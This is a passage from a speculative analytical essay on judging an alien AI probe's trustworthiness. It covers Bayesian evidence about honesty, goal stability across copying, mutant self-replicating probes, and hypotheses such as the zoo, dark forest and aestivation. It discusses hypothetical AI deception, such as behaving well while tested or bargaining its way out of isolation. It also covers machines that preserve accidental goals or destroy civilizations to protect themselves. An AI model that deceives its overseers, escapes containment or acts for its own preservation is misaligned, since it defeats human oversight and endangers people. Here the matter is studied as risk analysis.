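The comparison with a rover gets weaker with distance. A probe at Alpha Centauri would wait almost nine years for an answer from home, and Hein and Baxter conclude that it could not rely on waiting. At 1,000 light years, the delay is 2,000 years. A probe that waits anyway is harder to explain than a rover that waits, but several possible explanations have nothing to do with distrust.

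One reason a probe might be simple is weight. Hein and Baxter estimate that a computer as powerful as a human brain would weigh dozens to hundreds of tons on a spacecraft of the 2050s. At a given speed, a 100-ton probe needs 10,000 times as much energy as the 10-kilogram probe in Ivliev's calculation. A square kilometre of solar collectors could supply the energy for Ivliev's launch in nine hours, but would need about ten years for the heavier probe. *Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (2016) adds that such a payload needs a lot of power and must get rid of its heat, so it would probably settle in an orbit close to the star. Both estimates extrapolate from human technology, and an old civilization might do far better. Still, a small, cold object in the outer solar system may be simple because a simple probe takes less energy to launch.

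The probe may also be following a rule. Hein and Baxter's "Ambassador" is a probe equipped to handle first contact within set limits, such as a ban on interfering. It could be very intelligent and completely trusted by its makers, and still look from Earth as though it was waiting for permission. Or the probe may be a receiving station. Hein and Baxter also describe an AI that travels between star systems as a signal, at the speed of light, and runs on whatever hardware it finds on arrival. The probe near Earth could then be a computer with nothing running on it because the AI hasn't arrived yet.

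Makers may distrust their machines for reasons other than the AI's goals. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that wise civilizations would never build self-replicating probes. According to the summary in *[LINK] Fermi Paradox paper touching on FAI*, a forum post ("FAI" is short for friendly AI), they feared that a mutation might make the probes attack the home world or multiply without limit. This worry is about copying errors, so it applies even to a probe no more intelligent than a bacterium. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* describes an engineering solution, a built-in limit on replication like the one that stops human cells from dividing indefinitely. Careful makers might add such a limit even to machines whose goals they fully trusted.

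A rough calculation shows how strongly a simple, waiting probe suggests that its makers couldn't trust an autonomous AI. Suppose makers who couldn't trust one would send such a probe 90% of the time, and makers who could would still do so 60% of the time because it takes fewer resources. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who thought the two kinds of makers equally likely would raise the probability of distrust from 50% to 60%. If people then found that the probe carried an enormous computer, and that its makers had locked it so that it could do nothing without a signed order, saving resources would no longer explain the design. If distrusting makers would build such a probe 90% of the time and trusting makers only 10%, the ratio is 9, and the probability of distrust rises from the original 50% to 90%.

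Even then, the lock would not prove that alignment is impossible. Hein and Baxter ask how anyone could be sure that a probe able to rewrite its own goals would do no harm. The makers could have built an aligned AI without being able to confirm that it was aligned. The lock also dates from the launch, so if the probe left home 50,000 years ago, its makers have had 50,000 years since then to solve the problem or be killed by it. It would be worth finding out whether anyone still answers the probe's reports.

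### Words that cost nothing

If the machine can talk, people will ask it what happened to its makers. It might reply that they are well, that it serves them gladly and that it wishes humanity no harm. An honest, benevolent machine would say this, but so would a deceptive one, since the lie is easy to tell and might help it. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the reply barely changes the odds that the machine is benevolent. A confession that it had destroyed its makers would be more informative, because a machine that had done so and wanted our trust would be unlikely to admit it. However, it might confess falsely to frighten us.

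The starting odds that the account is honest may also be worse than they look, because those who gain most from being believed have the most reason to talk. Turchin makes this argument about radio messages in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, estimating that a civilization taken over by a self-spreading AI would put about ten million times as much effort into transmitting as a healthy one. If the galaxy held ten million healthy civilizations and one that had been taken over, a random message would be equally likely to come from either kind. His standard for healthy civilizations is a single case, humanity, which spends very little on messages to aliens. The argument applies to a visiting machine only if machines that want our trust are also more likely to travel.

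Turchin accepts that an offer of help might be sincere, but he points out that a warning could be a trick, for instance to scare humanity away from a technology it needs. In one of his examples, 99% of civilizations like ours die out and an alien AI is equally likely to save us or kill us, so accepting its help would raise our chance of survival from 1% to 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but a hostile sender would want us to believe both the 99% figure and the even odds, so we shouldn't rely on the sender for either.

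Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no civilization can be perfectly certain of another's intentions, and sees no obvious way to align an alien AI with human interests. Perfect certainty is too strict a standard, since people never have it about each other either. But a claim about intentions does need evidence beyond the claim itself.

Some messages are risky to examine at all. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, distinguish plain text and simple pictures, which people can print and read, from anything complex enough to need a computer. The boundary is easy to cross by accident, because even TeX, a mathematical typesetting system, is a full programming language. They argue that no procedure can certify a complex message as safe. Locking an alien program in an isolated computer would not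 be enough, because people would still have to talk to it to benefit from it. It could repeatedly offer them something valuable, such as a cure for cancer, in return for a small concession. Hippke and Learned still think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large, and they strongly encourage people to read an incoming message.

### Claims that people could check

A mathematical proof is the clearest case of something people could accept without trusting the machine. Proof-checking software tests each step against fixed rules, so it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why. People could copy the proof as plain text and check it with their own programs. However, a proof establishes only its conclusion. A proof of a hard theorem shows that the machine is good at mathematics, but a deceptive machine might be good at mathematics too.

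Proofs about the machine itself would be more interesting but much harder to use. Hein and Baxter discuss the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward. Such a machine could give us a valid proof that its latest change met this standard, even if its reward gives no weight to human lives. If it offered a proof that a certain program never harms people, checking the proof would not show whether the formal definition of "harm" covers what we care about, or whether the machine actually runs that program.

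A working alignment method would be the most valuable thing the machine could give us. If it came as a plain description, researchers could write their own code for it and test it on small AI systems they had built. They could give some of those systems hidden bad goals, have a separate team apply the method without knowing which ones, and count how many it repaired. But the method could pass every test on small systems and still fail, by accident or by design, on one too powerful to test safely, so people would also have to understand why it works.

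The method's success would also not show what happened to the makers. They may have used it and survived, or found it too late, or the machine may have worked it out alone after they were gone. Humanity could use a sound method in any of these cases.

Astronomers could check parts of an archive. Suppose it records that the makers' last CFC factories closed 2,000 years before the light now reaching Earth left their planet. Astronomers should then find long-lived CFCs there and no short-lived ones. If they find both, the archive is wrong or production has resumed. They could also compare the archive's dates for exploding stars with the ages of the remnants. A match would show that the archive dates such events accurately, but a capable machine could have watched the same explosions and written a false history to fit them. Astronomical observations could not confirm who gave the orders or whether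 the makers agreed to what happened.

Past accuracy is also limited evidence of honesty, because a sensible deceiver would tell the truth whenever it expected a check. Suppose the machine makes ten claims that we can check, and all ten are true. If a deceiver would lie on half of such claims, this record multiplies the odds that the machine is honest by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If a deceiver would lie on only 5% of them, the record multiplies the odds by 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7. To learn more, people would have to check claims that the machine thought they couldn't check.

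If the makers are alive, they could tell us things we can't learn from the archive. *Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* suggests that humanity, while it still controls its own transmitters, should warn others to build nothing from Earth's messages until they have verified that no malicious AI is in charge here. A similar warning from the machine's makers, sent before their AI could stop it, would be much better evidence than anything they said afterwards. If we asked them now, the answer would take at least one round trip at the speed of light, and a machine that controlled their transmitters could write it.

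### Judging the machine by its conduct

In Scientific American's *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*, the astronomer Avi Loeb warns that first impressions of a probe can mislead, as the Trojan Horse did. He proposes studying what kind of data the probe is looking for and then how it responds to our actions. He also wants governments to coordinate, because mixed messages from Earth would make its responses hard to interpret.

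The machine's actions are better evidence than its words when they require a sacrifice. Looking at military bases requires none and fits several motives, since a cautious friend would also want to know about our weapons. It would be stronger evidence if the machine gave up something it had worked for, such as a mine on an asteroid, after people asked it to leave. But a machine planning for the next 10,000 years could lose a mine with little harm to its plans. And if it knows that people are testing it, good behaviour mainly shows that it knows what they hope to see.

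Loeb expects people will eventually need their own AI to interpret the alien one. They would have to trust the interpreter too, but they could at least inspect its code, retrain it, and test it on cases where they already know the answer.

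## What great age and stable behaviour would show

A machine might behave well for a decade to win people's trust. But if its lineage had behaved the same way for millions of years, nearly all of that time would have passed before anyone on Earth could have noticed, so the behaviour was probably not meant to deceive us. What we could conclude from such a record would depend on what had stayed the same.

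The hardware might have lasted, through durable parts, repair or copying. The goals might have stayed fixed, even if no original part survives. If the line consists of many machines, they might also have remained one society instead of splitting into factions. One kind of stability doesn't guarantee another. A Voyager probe may drift for millions of years, but it has no goals to keep. A line of probes could fill the galaxy with working machines that no longer do what their makers sent them to do. Machines with identical goals could still go to war if each one's goal was to protect its own star system.

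### How a goal could survive copying

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can) would make it possible to preserve a set of values for millions of years or longer. They call this "lock-in". They reason that AGI would allow complex values to exist in digital form, error correction would keep the record accurate, and storage in many places would protect it from local disasters. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent being could then interrupt an institution built on those values.

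The simplest form of error correction stores each bit several times and regularly resets all the copies to the majority value. Suppose each stored bit has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping per day, a plausible figure for ordinary computer memory. A single copy has a 0.4% chance of lasting a billion years without a flip. With three copies, reset daily, a petabyte of data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would accumulate about two million errors in that time. With five copies, the chance of even one error in the whole petabyte is about 1 in 10,000.

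Voting among copies doesn't help if an asteroid destroys them all, so the machine would keep a full set of five copies at each of five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance of destruction per day and the others replace it within a day, the chance of losing all five sites together in a billion years is about 0.04%. Keeping 25 copies would be wasteful for most data but practical for a few essential files.

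These figures hold only if the copies fail independently. A faulty update that reaches every copy would defeat the vote. If such a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the goals have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies there are.

The scheme also works best if the goals are stored separately from the rest of the machine's thinking. But a mind that learns is supposed to change, and its goals may be spread through the parts that do the learning. One participant in *the control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a forum discussion, objects that people credit error-correcting codes with a "magical quality" when they expect them to protect a whole system's behaviour as well as its bits. The objection is fair, because a machine could store the sentence "protect living things" perfectly and still gradually change what it counts as living.

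Mutual checking might help. Several machines could examine each other before any of them made an important change to itself. The line could also keep a frozen copy of its original mind, wake it every century and ask it to judge the current machines' plans. But a mind frozen a million years ago might not understand the plans and would depend on the current machines to explain them.

### A thousand generations

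Suppose each act of copying alters the goals with probability u, and that altered goals never change back. The share of machines with unaltered goals after n generations is then

(1 − u)ⁿ

if altered and unaltered machines copy themselves equally often. In a model described below, a probe takes about 500 years to build its successors and they take another 500 to reach the next star. At that pace, 1,000 generations last a million years, and 20,000 generations would be enough to cross the galaxy in hops of 5 light years. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copyings in total, roughly one per star.

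| Chance of alteration per copying (u) | Unaltered after 1,000 generations | Unaltered after 20,000 generations | New alterations in 100 billion copyings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | practically none | 100 million |
| 0.000001 | 99.9% | 98% | 100,000 |
| 0.00000000001 | practically all | practically all | 1 |

If the error rate were one in a million, almost any machine we met would still have its original goals, but the galaxy would contain 100,000 places where an error had occurred.

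Those errors matter much more if altered machines copy themselves faster. If u is one in a million and altered machines leave 1% more descendants per generation, about 32% of machines are unaltered after 1,000 generations, rather than 99.9%. After 2,000 generations, only about one in 44,000 still has the original goals. Hanson's point about reproduction applies here too. Very accurate copying isn't enough to keep a whole population's goals fixed unless something also stops the rare failures from spreading.

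We can infer less from one unaltered machine than its age might suggest. After 1,000 generations, intact goals are only 2.7 times as likely if u is one in a million as if it is one in a thousand. After 10,000 generations, they are about 22,000 times as likely. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the number of copyings, and a very old line may have had few. Ivliev expects strictly controlled copying, which would be slow. He also thinks full self-replication is unnecessary, since probes could repair themselves, carry spares and leave the building of new probes to a few mature sites. A machine from such a line might be a million years old and only three copyings away from the original.

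### Worn tools and mutant probes

Copying can fail even when the software is perfect. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, compares a self-replicating probe (also called a von Neumann probe) to a living cell. Ribosomes, which build a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein, so they build their own successors. If they are too inaccurate, each generation makes more mistakes than the last until production collapses, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Above a critical accuracy, the error rate settles at a stable level, and living cells are normally above that threshold. A probe's machine tools also make the next machine tools, so small errors in cutting and welding can get worse from one generation to the next even if the blueprint doesn't change.

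Kowald illustrates this with a toy model, in which a probe's working condition after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ and the time needed to build the next generation is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where S_d is the condition at which replication stops altogether. He sets q at 0.95, so each generation works 5% less well than the one before, and S_d at 0.1. He chooses k so that the first replication takes 500 years. The probes fly at 1% of the speed of light between stars 5 light years apart. They cover the first 100 light years in 29,000 years, but need another 114,000 for the next 100, and replication breaks down at the forty-fifth generation. The probes never get beyond 225 light years from home.

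On these numbers, the last successful replication finishes about 320,000 years after the start, so a line of probes still copying itself after several million years would have to copy more accurately. Kowald acknowledges that this is possible but argues that nobody would want to build such probes, because makers who live for a few thousand years at most prefer quick results nearby, and less accurate probes are smaller and faster to build. But this has to hold for every civilization, including any whose decisions are made by machines that don't expect to die. An old line that still replicated would show that somebody did build the more accurate probes.

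Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* (2026) asks whether any material could survive a journey of 10,000 years or more. The metallurgist suspects that the real limits on such probes are the ageing of materials and the difficulty of making every part from what a probe finds on arrival. A working machine of great age would also show that materials can last that long, even if its goals had changed completely along the way.

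The opposite failure is a probe that works well but does the wrong thing. The physicist Frank Tipler had proposed a safeguard against mutation before Carl Sagan and William Newman set out to rebut his case for self-replicating probes in 1983. According to Wiley, Tipler thought that engineers could build in restrictions that stop any altered copy from working. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole blueprint, might be enough. A new probe would recalculate the number and would not start if it didn't match. A random error slips past a good 64-bit checksum about once in 2 × 10¹⁹ times. Wiley adds that a human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, 100,000 times as many as the copyings needed to fill the galaxy, and many people never get cancer. The comparison is encouraging if a probe copies itself at least as reliably as a cell does. But a body also has an immune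 system that can reach every cell, while a faulty probe may be many light years from the nearest healthy one.

What would happen if some mutants got through? The most studied case is a probe that stops recognizing its relatives and takes them apart for materials. Biologists describe predators and prey with the Lotka-Volterra equations. For x original probes and y predators, these are:

dx/dt = αx − βxy

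dy/dt = δxy − γy

The original probes copy themselves at rate α, and their numbers fall whenever predators find them. The predators multiply by consuming originals and break down at rate γ.

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, ran a version of this model on a network of 500 stars. Each star could support a limited number of originals, and both kinds of probe travelled between stars. Large numbers of originals survived. At an isolated star with room for 20,000 originals, his parameters lead to a balance of 1,000 originals and about 430 predators. In the network, the populations sometimes rose and fell in cycles of about 9 million years, and when few probes travelled between stars, the whole system took 200 to 400 million years to settle down.

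Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, point out that these predators starve without prey, as foxes would without rabbits, whereas a mutant probe could still mine asteroids. They therefore add two terms to the second equation. Ay represents growth from ordinary resources, and the small term Bx represents originals that turn into predators. If A is larger than γ, the originals go extinct. The predators then multiply about as fast as the originals would have without mutation, and Chen and colleagues expect later mutants to replace them in turn.

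In that model, the line spreads while its behaviour is repeatedly replaced. So a machine line's survival for 10 million years is no evidence that it still does what the first machines did. But the model includes no estimate of how often such a mutation occurs, and it puts all the probes in one place. Wiley argues that in an expanding population, predators could hardly catch the outermost probes, because the predators start behind them and must also stop to copy themselves. The first machine to reach a new star might then still have the original goals even if mutants had taken over the region behind it.

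Chen and colleagues also consider a kill code that shuts a probe down when it has mutated too far. They advise against it because linking a probe's ability to recognize its relatives with its search for resources makes one mutation more likely to disturb both. That could produce predators that feed only on the original probes, which would slow the spread. The advice suits makers who mainly want a lot of probes, but makers who cared what their probes did might accept slower growth for some chance of stopping the mutants.

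### Keeping one society together

Machines in one place can compare their goals every day, but machines around different stars have to wait for light to travel between them. If five sites are up to 100 light years apart, one round of voting takes about 200 years. At the memory error rate assumed earlier, a petabyte with one copy at each site and no local correction would pick up about half a million errors in a billion years. With daily voting, the chance of even one error in that time would be 1 in 10,000.

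Each site could easily correct its own memory, so random storage errors need not split the society. A change that all the machines at one star agree on is harder to handle, because it would pass local checks and machines at other stars might not hear about it until a century later. By then, the altered machines would have already built new probes. The society could limit this risk by forbidding members to change their goals without the others' permission, but a group that had already decided to leave could ignore the rule.

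One well-behaved machine near Earth would therefore tell us little about the unity of its society. It might belong to a majority that had kept its original goals, or to the only branch that had. Finding related machines from branches that separated long ago would help. Suppose ten branches had each gone through 1,000 generations independently. The chance that all of them still had the same goals would be 99% if the chance of a change per generation (u) were one in a million, but less than 0.01% if u were one in a thousand. Finding the same goals in all ten would therefore be evidence of how well one line preserves its goals, but not that unrelated machines end up with the same ones.

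### A bad goal can be just as stable

People who build an AI that can improve itself need its goals to survive the improvements, and nobody on Earth knows whether that is possible over long periods. If we could establish that one old line of alien machines had kept its goals through thousands of copyings and redesigns, we would know that it is possible for at least some goal.

Building an aligned AI also requires choosing a goal that the makers would endorse and getting the machine to adopt it. Long stability is no evidence that either step succeeded. Makers might want a machine to guard their forests, but train it in a way that leads it to value one shade of green instead. The machine could protect that preference with 25 copies and a daily vote as easily as it could protect the intended goal.

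A machine that wants more green would also have a reason to preserve that goal, because it can expect less green if its successors want something else. The same reasoning applies to nearly any final goal, which makes this a case of instrumental convergence. If a capable machine would preserve an accidental goal as carefully as a well-chosen one, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million years of stable behaviour doesn't change the odds that its makers got what they wanted.

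Perfectly constant behaviour might count slightly against alignment. Over a million years, living makers would probably change their minds about many things, and a machine that served them would change what it did. A line of machines that had behaved identically throughout might have stopped responding to anyone's wishes. But its makers might instead have asked for something permanent, or died early and left standing orders. Steady behaviour and steady goals need separate evidence, because a machine whose only goal was to follow its makers' wishes could keep that goal while its behaviour changed many times.

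### Do only peaceful civilizations last?

In their 1983 paper, Sagan and Newman offered a more hopeful reading of great age. They argued that any civilization able to travel between stars can also build weapons powerful enough to destroy itself. In their view, civilizations that stay violent soon destroy themselves, so those that last have learned to control their aggression and are ready to live peacefully with others. Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014) notes that Sagan, who was warning humanity about nuclear war, had clear political and moral motives for this view, and that the danger could be updated to engineered plagues or rebellious AI.

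A species that keeps fighting itself with such weapons will probably not survive for a million years. But this selects for peace only among those who could destroy each other. Attacking a much weaker stranger carries no such risk, so the argument doesn't rule out civilizations that are peaceful among themselves but ruthless towards others. Argentine ants, for example, tolerate members of their own supercolony over hundreds of kilometres but attack ants from outside it.

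The share of surviving civilizations that are hostile to outsiders depends on how closely such hostility is linked to internal violence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all civilizations are violent among themselves, and that 80% of these and 40% of the peaceful ones are hostile to outsiders. Then 60% are hostile overall. Once the violent civilizations have destroyed themselves, the share falls to 40%. If internal violence and hostility to outsiders are unrelated, the share doesn't fall. It could even rise if lasting peace usually comes about because one faction conquers all the others.

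Forgan criticizes Sagan and Newman's separate claim that wise civilizations would refrain from building self-replicating probes. He objects that civilizations are not unified, and that with advanced enough technology a very small group could build the probes anyway, or wipe out its own species. This also weakens the survival argument, because a peaceful majority isn't enough to save a civilization that a handful of people can end. The civilizations that last may be those that watch and control their members most closely.

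The argument is also about the makers of an alien machine, and the machine may have outlived or replaced them. A single AI that runs a whole star system has no equals there to fight, so it can last without learning to tolerate them.

### Telling age and constancy from a short look

Humans would have observed the machine for only years or decades, so they would need physical evidence of its earlier history. Laboratories already work out how long meteorites have travelled through space by measuring the rare isotopes that cosmic rays produce in them. The same method could date the machine's surfaces if people could get a sample. The makers might also have supplied a clock, as humans did with the Voyager spacecraft. The cover of the record on each Voyager carries a little uranium-238, whose slow decay would let a finder estimate when the spacecraft was launched.

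A machine that replaced its parts every thousand years would look young however long it had been running. Its oldest manufactured part would normally give a minimum age, unless the machine had salvaged that part from something else. These dating methods would not reveal how many times the machine's line had been copied. To find out how severely its goals had been tested, people would need its design records or other machines from the same line.

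Stable behaviour is harder to establish than great age. Suppose the machine changes its behaviour at random, at an average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing no change in T years is e^(−λT), so if we see none, we can be 95% confident only that λ is below about 3/T. Ten years without a change would rule out changes more often than about once every three years. To rule out changes more often than once in a million years, we would have to watch for three million. Forgan similarly notes that human searches cover less than a century, a tiny part of one cycle in his predator-prey model, so even a confirmed detection would hardly constrain the model.

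The solar system might hold a longer record of the machine's behaviour. If it had mined asteroids, the age of each exposed surface would show when it dug there. Regular small pits spread over 5 million years would suggest steady habits, while one enormous quarry from 2 million years ago would suggest that something had changed. An absence of traces would be ambiguous, since the machine might have been restrained, dormant or somewhere else. A million years of dormancy would be a poor test of its goals, because the machine would have made no decisions in that time.

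Even a complete record would mostly cover one kind of situation. For nearly all of those millions of years, Earth had no radio transmitters, rockets or computers, and nothing on it could have threatened the machine or competed with it. Only about the last century would show how the machine treats a civilization that is beginning to build machines of its own.

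## Why a powerful machine might leave us alone

For most of Earth's history, nothing on the planet could have stopped a capable alien machine from taking it apart. In one online debate about alien visitors, a participant argued that only a moral judgement can explain why a machine that has reached us has not eliminated us. Anybody who can cross interstellar space has probably long had advanced AI and can do nearly anything physics allows. That AI would use planets and stars as raw material even if it had nothing against their inhabitants, because material is useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). On this view, only ethics could outweigh the value of that material.

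The argument would be stronger if a machine had to give up more to spare Earth. Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the Sun's planets and catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A machine that used everything else would lose very little by leaving Earth alone, so even a slight reason would be enough. That reason could be moral, but it could also be curiosity, or a small worry about who else might be watching. Earth's small share of these resources doesn't explain why the machine would leave the rest of the solar system alone too, if it has.

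### Regard for living worlds

The usual moral explanation is the zoo hypothesis. As Lane recounts, Ball proposed in 1973 that one or more civilizations keep Earth as a wilderness preserve so that humanity can develop on its own. A keeper with that motive would avoid contact, stop other visitors from interfering and get its materials from lifeless places.

In some versions, contact depends on our meeting a standard. *Why aliens may not want to talk to us*, a popular science article, reports a proposal by Erik Geslin of Noroff University to add a "will to contact" to the Drake equation, because older civilizations might watch us and decide that we don't yet deserve a conversation. The silence should then end once we meet their standard, but nobody knows what it is, so continued silence could always mean that we still fall short.

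Lane mentions two objections to the zoo hypothesis, that every civilization would have to follow the same rule and that the keepers would have to stop us from seeing alien activity elsewhere in the galaxy. Finding a machine near Earth would weaken the first objection, since a single keeper could protect Earth if it was strong enough to turn others away. But the finding would not explain why the rest of the galaxy looks untouched.

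A preserve also need not have a moral purpose. In 1987 Fogg proposed the "interdict hypothesis", in which visitors leave Earth alone because advanced civilizations value information most and interfering would spoil it. Ball suggested a "laboratory" version in which humans are the experimental subjects. As long as the experimenters only watched, people on Earth could not tell the laboratory from a nature preserve.

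### Watching and learning

Vinding (2024), in *From AI to distant probes*, explores the research motive by imagining the probes that Earth's future rulers might send out. The probes would be most interested in civilizations that had nearly caught up with them, partly because these would show what fully developed civilizations elsewhere might be like. In *Essays on UFOs and Related Conjectures*, Vinding expects old civilizations to have very similar technology, since they all run into the same physical limits. Their values, institutions and ways of making decisions could still differ greatly, and a machine that expected to meet an equal one day would badly want to know about them. Watching young civilizations develop might be its best preparation. Vinding argues that this motive makes sense for a wide range of goals, and that watchers who had it would mostly stay out of sight.

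In the blog posts collected as *Our Future*, Hanson reaches a similar view of the loud civilizations described earlier, which he also calls "grabby". Until they meet another expanding civilization, the few quiet ones they have found will be among their main sources of data about what to expect. If humanity were still around when they arrived, they would probably give up substantial resources to preserve us so they could learn from us. He adds that more advanced technology might give them other ways to learn, which would be less pleasant for us.

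That qualification weakens the protection considerably. If a machine could record every brain and every living cell on Earth, it might prefer the recording, which would take up less room and couldn't fight back. Lane suggests it might still want the original because a living planet keeps producing new art, ideas and techniques that outsiders can't predict from theory, so a single visit would not exhaust it.

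Lane combines this motive with self-preservation. In his account, a visiting agent keeps gathering information until the danger from the civilization exceeds the value of what the agent is learning, and then "terminates" the civilization. He uses the word for any action that removes the threat, whether or not that means extinction. Until then, the agent hides because people who knew about it might interfere with it, learn from its technology, or develop differently than they would have on their own.

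A machine's interest in studying us would offer little safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a year of watching Earth is worth 1 unit to the machine and its own future is worth a million. Considering only these two values, it should act once the chance that humans will destroy that future exceeds one in a million per year. A machine with a longer future has more to lose, so it should act sooner. It might choose a milder remedy that let the study continue, such as disabling our rockets, but we could hardly count on that.

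The research motive also fits awkwardly with a machine that people have confirmed. Lane answers that spies make mistakes and that some disclosures may be deliberate, for instance to test our defences. This could explain a brief sighting, but a machine that stayed in plain view for years would contaminate the culture it had come to study.

### Keeping out of sight

Restraint could also come from fear. The novelist Liu Cixin compared the universe to a dark forest in which every civilization is an armed hunter. Nobody can be sure of a stranger's intentions, a weak civilization may become dangerous within a few centuries, and a surprise attack could succeed before the victim knew it had an enemy. The safest policy is therefore to hide and to destroy anyone you find. Lane points out, however, that a machine that cared only about its safety would have sent probes to sterilize planets like ours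 long before anyone here built a radio, yet life on Earth has survived.

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) supposes that life is common and that meetings between species from different planets have often ended badly for the more conspicuous one. After enough time, most of the survivors would be inconspicuous, whether or not they had planned it. Some would be hiding, while others would have lacked the initiative to leave home or would live on resources that nobody else recognized as valuable. By the same logic, an alien machine could be quiet without having any reason to be, because the noisier machines had not survived.

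In Kent's account, attacking is also risky for the attacker. If a noisy planet suddenly falls silent, other observers may infer that somebody has taken it over and come to investigate. The attacker could make the victim appear to have destroyed itself, but that would be hard to believe if several neighbouring civilizations seemed to do so at nearly the same time. A cautious machine might therefore leave us alone to protect itself. But Kent thinks the same caution could lead it to get rid of us, because a noisy neighbour draws attention to the whole neighbourhood. Our safety would depend on which risk it thought was greater, and the risk of leaving us alone has grown because we make more noise than we used to.

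In a 2015 post, Hanson doubts that a galaxy could stay full of hidden probes that destroy any technological civilization they find. He argues that some probes would eventually try to grow rapidly in a region they seemed to control, and that once one succeeded, its rivals would have little chance of stopping it. Kent concedes that evolution might not favour hiding, and that the outcome depends on too many unknowns to model convincingly. One distinctive implication of his account is that a machine hiding on purpose should be less restrained wherever it thinks nobody can see it.

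### Agreements and enforced rules

Vinding now studies the broader possibility of quiet expansion full time. In *I'm leaving the Center for Reducing Suffering to pursue independent research*, he defines quiet expansionist hypotheses as those in which advanced civilizations expand without being clearly visible on a cosmic scale. In his model, such a civilization spreads over a huge region but changes little in it. It lets life develop but prevents newcomers from becoming its equals.

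An agreement could keep several powers from grabbing resources. If each expects the rest to unite against anyone who breaks it, each is better off holding back, much as countries leave international waters unclaimed. A small group of rebels might try to escape, but a much larger majority could chase them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković add in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that two mature civilizations that met would probably be evenly matched, and that each could make an invasion pointless by threatening to destroy its own resources first. None of this requires kindness or shared values, but the parties must be able to detect cheating, which is difficult across thousands of light years.

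A single power could also impose the rule against colonizing space. Hanson describes such a power when he asks what aliens would have to be like if some UFOs were alien, though he doesn't claim that any are. In his scenario, life spread from one planet to the thousand or so stars that formed together with the Sun. More than 100 million years ago, a civilization at one of those stars decided never to colonize space, perhaps because it could not have governed its colonies, prevented wars between them or stopped them from evolving into something strange. It made an exception for expeditions to sibling stars with life, in case another civilization there broke the rule.

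In Hanson's scenario, any such expedition might itself go rogue, so the authorities at home gave it a simple plan with little discretion. It was to stay at the edge of our vision, act peacefully, show off impressive abilities and explain nothing. Social animals tend to imitate their high-status members, so the visitors hope that we will admire them, work out their rule and adopt it. They don't talk to us because we would probably hate something in their answers. If we don't comply, Hanson expects them to control us directly or exterminate us.

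Hanson breaks this story into four steps and gives each a prior probability of at least 10%, which makes the minimum for the whole story one in 10,000. Since most of the probability should lie above those minimums, he estimates the total at one in 1,000 or more. Ten percent looks generous for the last step, that the visitors would behave in this odd way. Hanson defends it by saying that we can't expect to predict the detailed behaviour of an alien civilization. But that is a reason to spread our probability over many possible behaviours, few of which would get as much as 10%.

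If the story were true, the machine's makers would have banned expansion because they could not guarantee what their distant descendants would want. The machine they sent here could be perfectly aligned with them, and its peaceful behaviour would be a tactic for getting strangers to obey.

### Waiting for a colder universe

To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest that old civilizations may be doing this on a cosmic scale. Their argument starts from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must spend to erase one bit of information:

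E ≥ kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At the 2.7 kelvin of today's background radiation, one joule can erase at most 3.8 × 10²² bits. In about 1.4 trillion years, the temperature will have reached its minimum of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and one joule could erase up to 3.9 × 10⁵² bits. A civilization that waited until then could do about 10³⁰ times as much computation with the same energy. Converting Earth's mass into energy at that point would allow more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe today.

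The realistic gain may be smaller, though still a factor of about 270 million. In 270 billion years, the universe will cool to around 10⁻⁸ kelvin. Quantum effects begin to matter more than heat at that temperature, so it might make sense to wake up then.

Sandberg and colleagues expect a civilization that sleeps this long to leave automatic systems behind to stop anyone from wasting its resources, for instance by forbidding young civilizations to launch self-replicating probes. A quiet machine near Earth could be one of these systems. In a popular outline quoted by Mind Matters (2020), Sandberg and Ćirković say that if we began building such probes and there were aestivators around, "they better stop us". They add that testing the hypothesis this way might be rather dangerous.

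Astronomers can test for sleepers more safely by looking for signs of large-scale engineering. The sleepers need not put out the stars, because a star like the Sun loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining. They might want to stop very heavy stars from forming, because these collapse into black holes and lock up about 2.5% of the material that goes into stars. If they valued every kilogram, including dark matter, they would also want to stop galaxies from colliding and flinging matter away. We would almost certainly notice engineering on that scale, and we see none, so Sandberg and colleagues infer that any sleepers nearby have more limited interests.

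Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object to the physics. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, out of the computer, and the argument for waiting assumes that all this entropy must go into the background radiation. But the universe today is full of hot things and cold things. A civilization could run an engine between a hot body and a cold one, use the work to erase bits, and put the entropy into the cold body. The number of bits it could erase before the two reached the same temperature is

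(S_max − S) / ln 2

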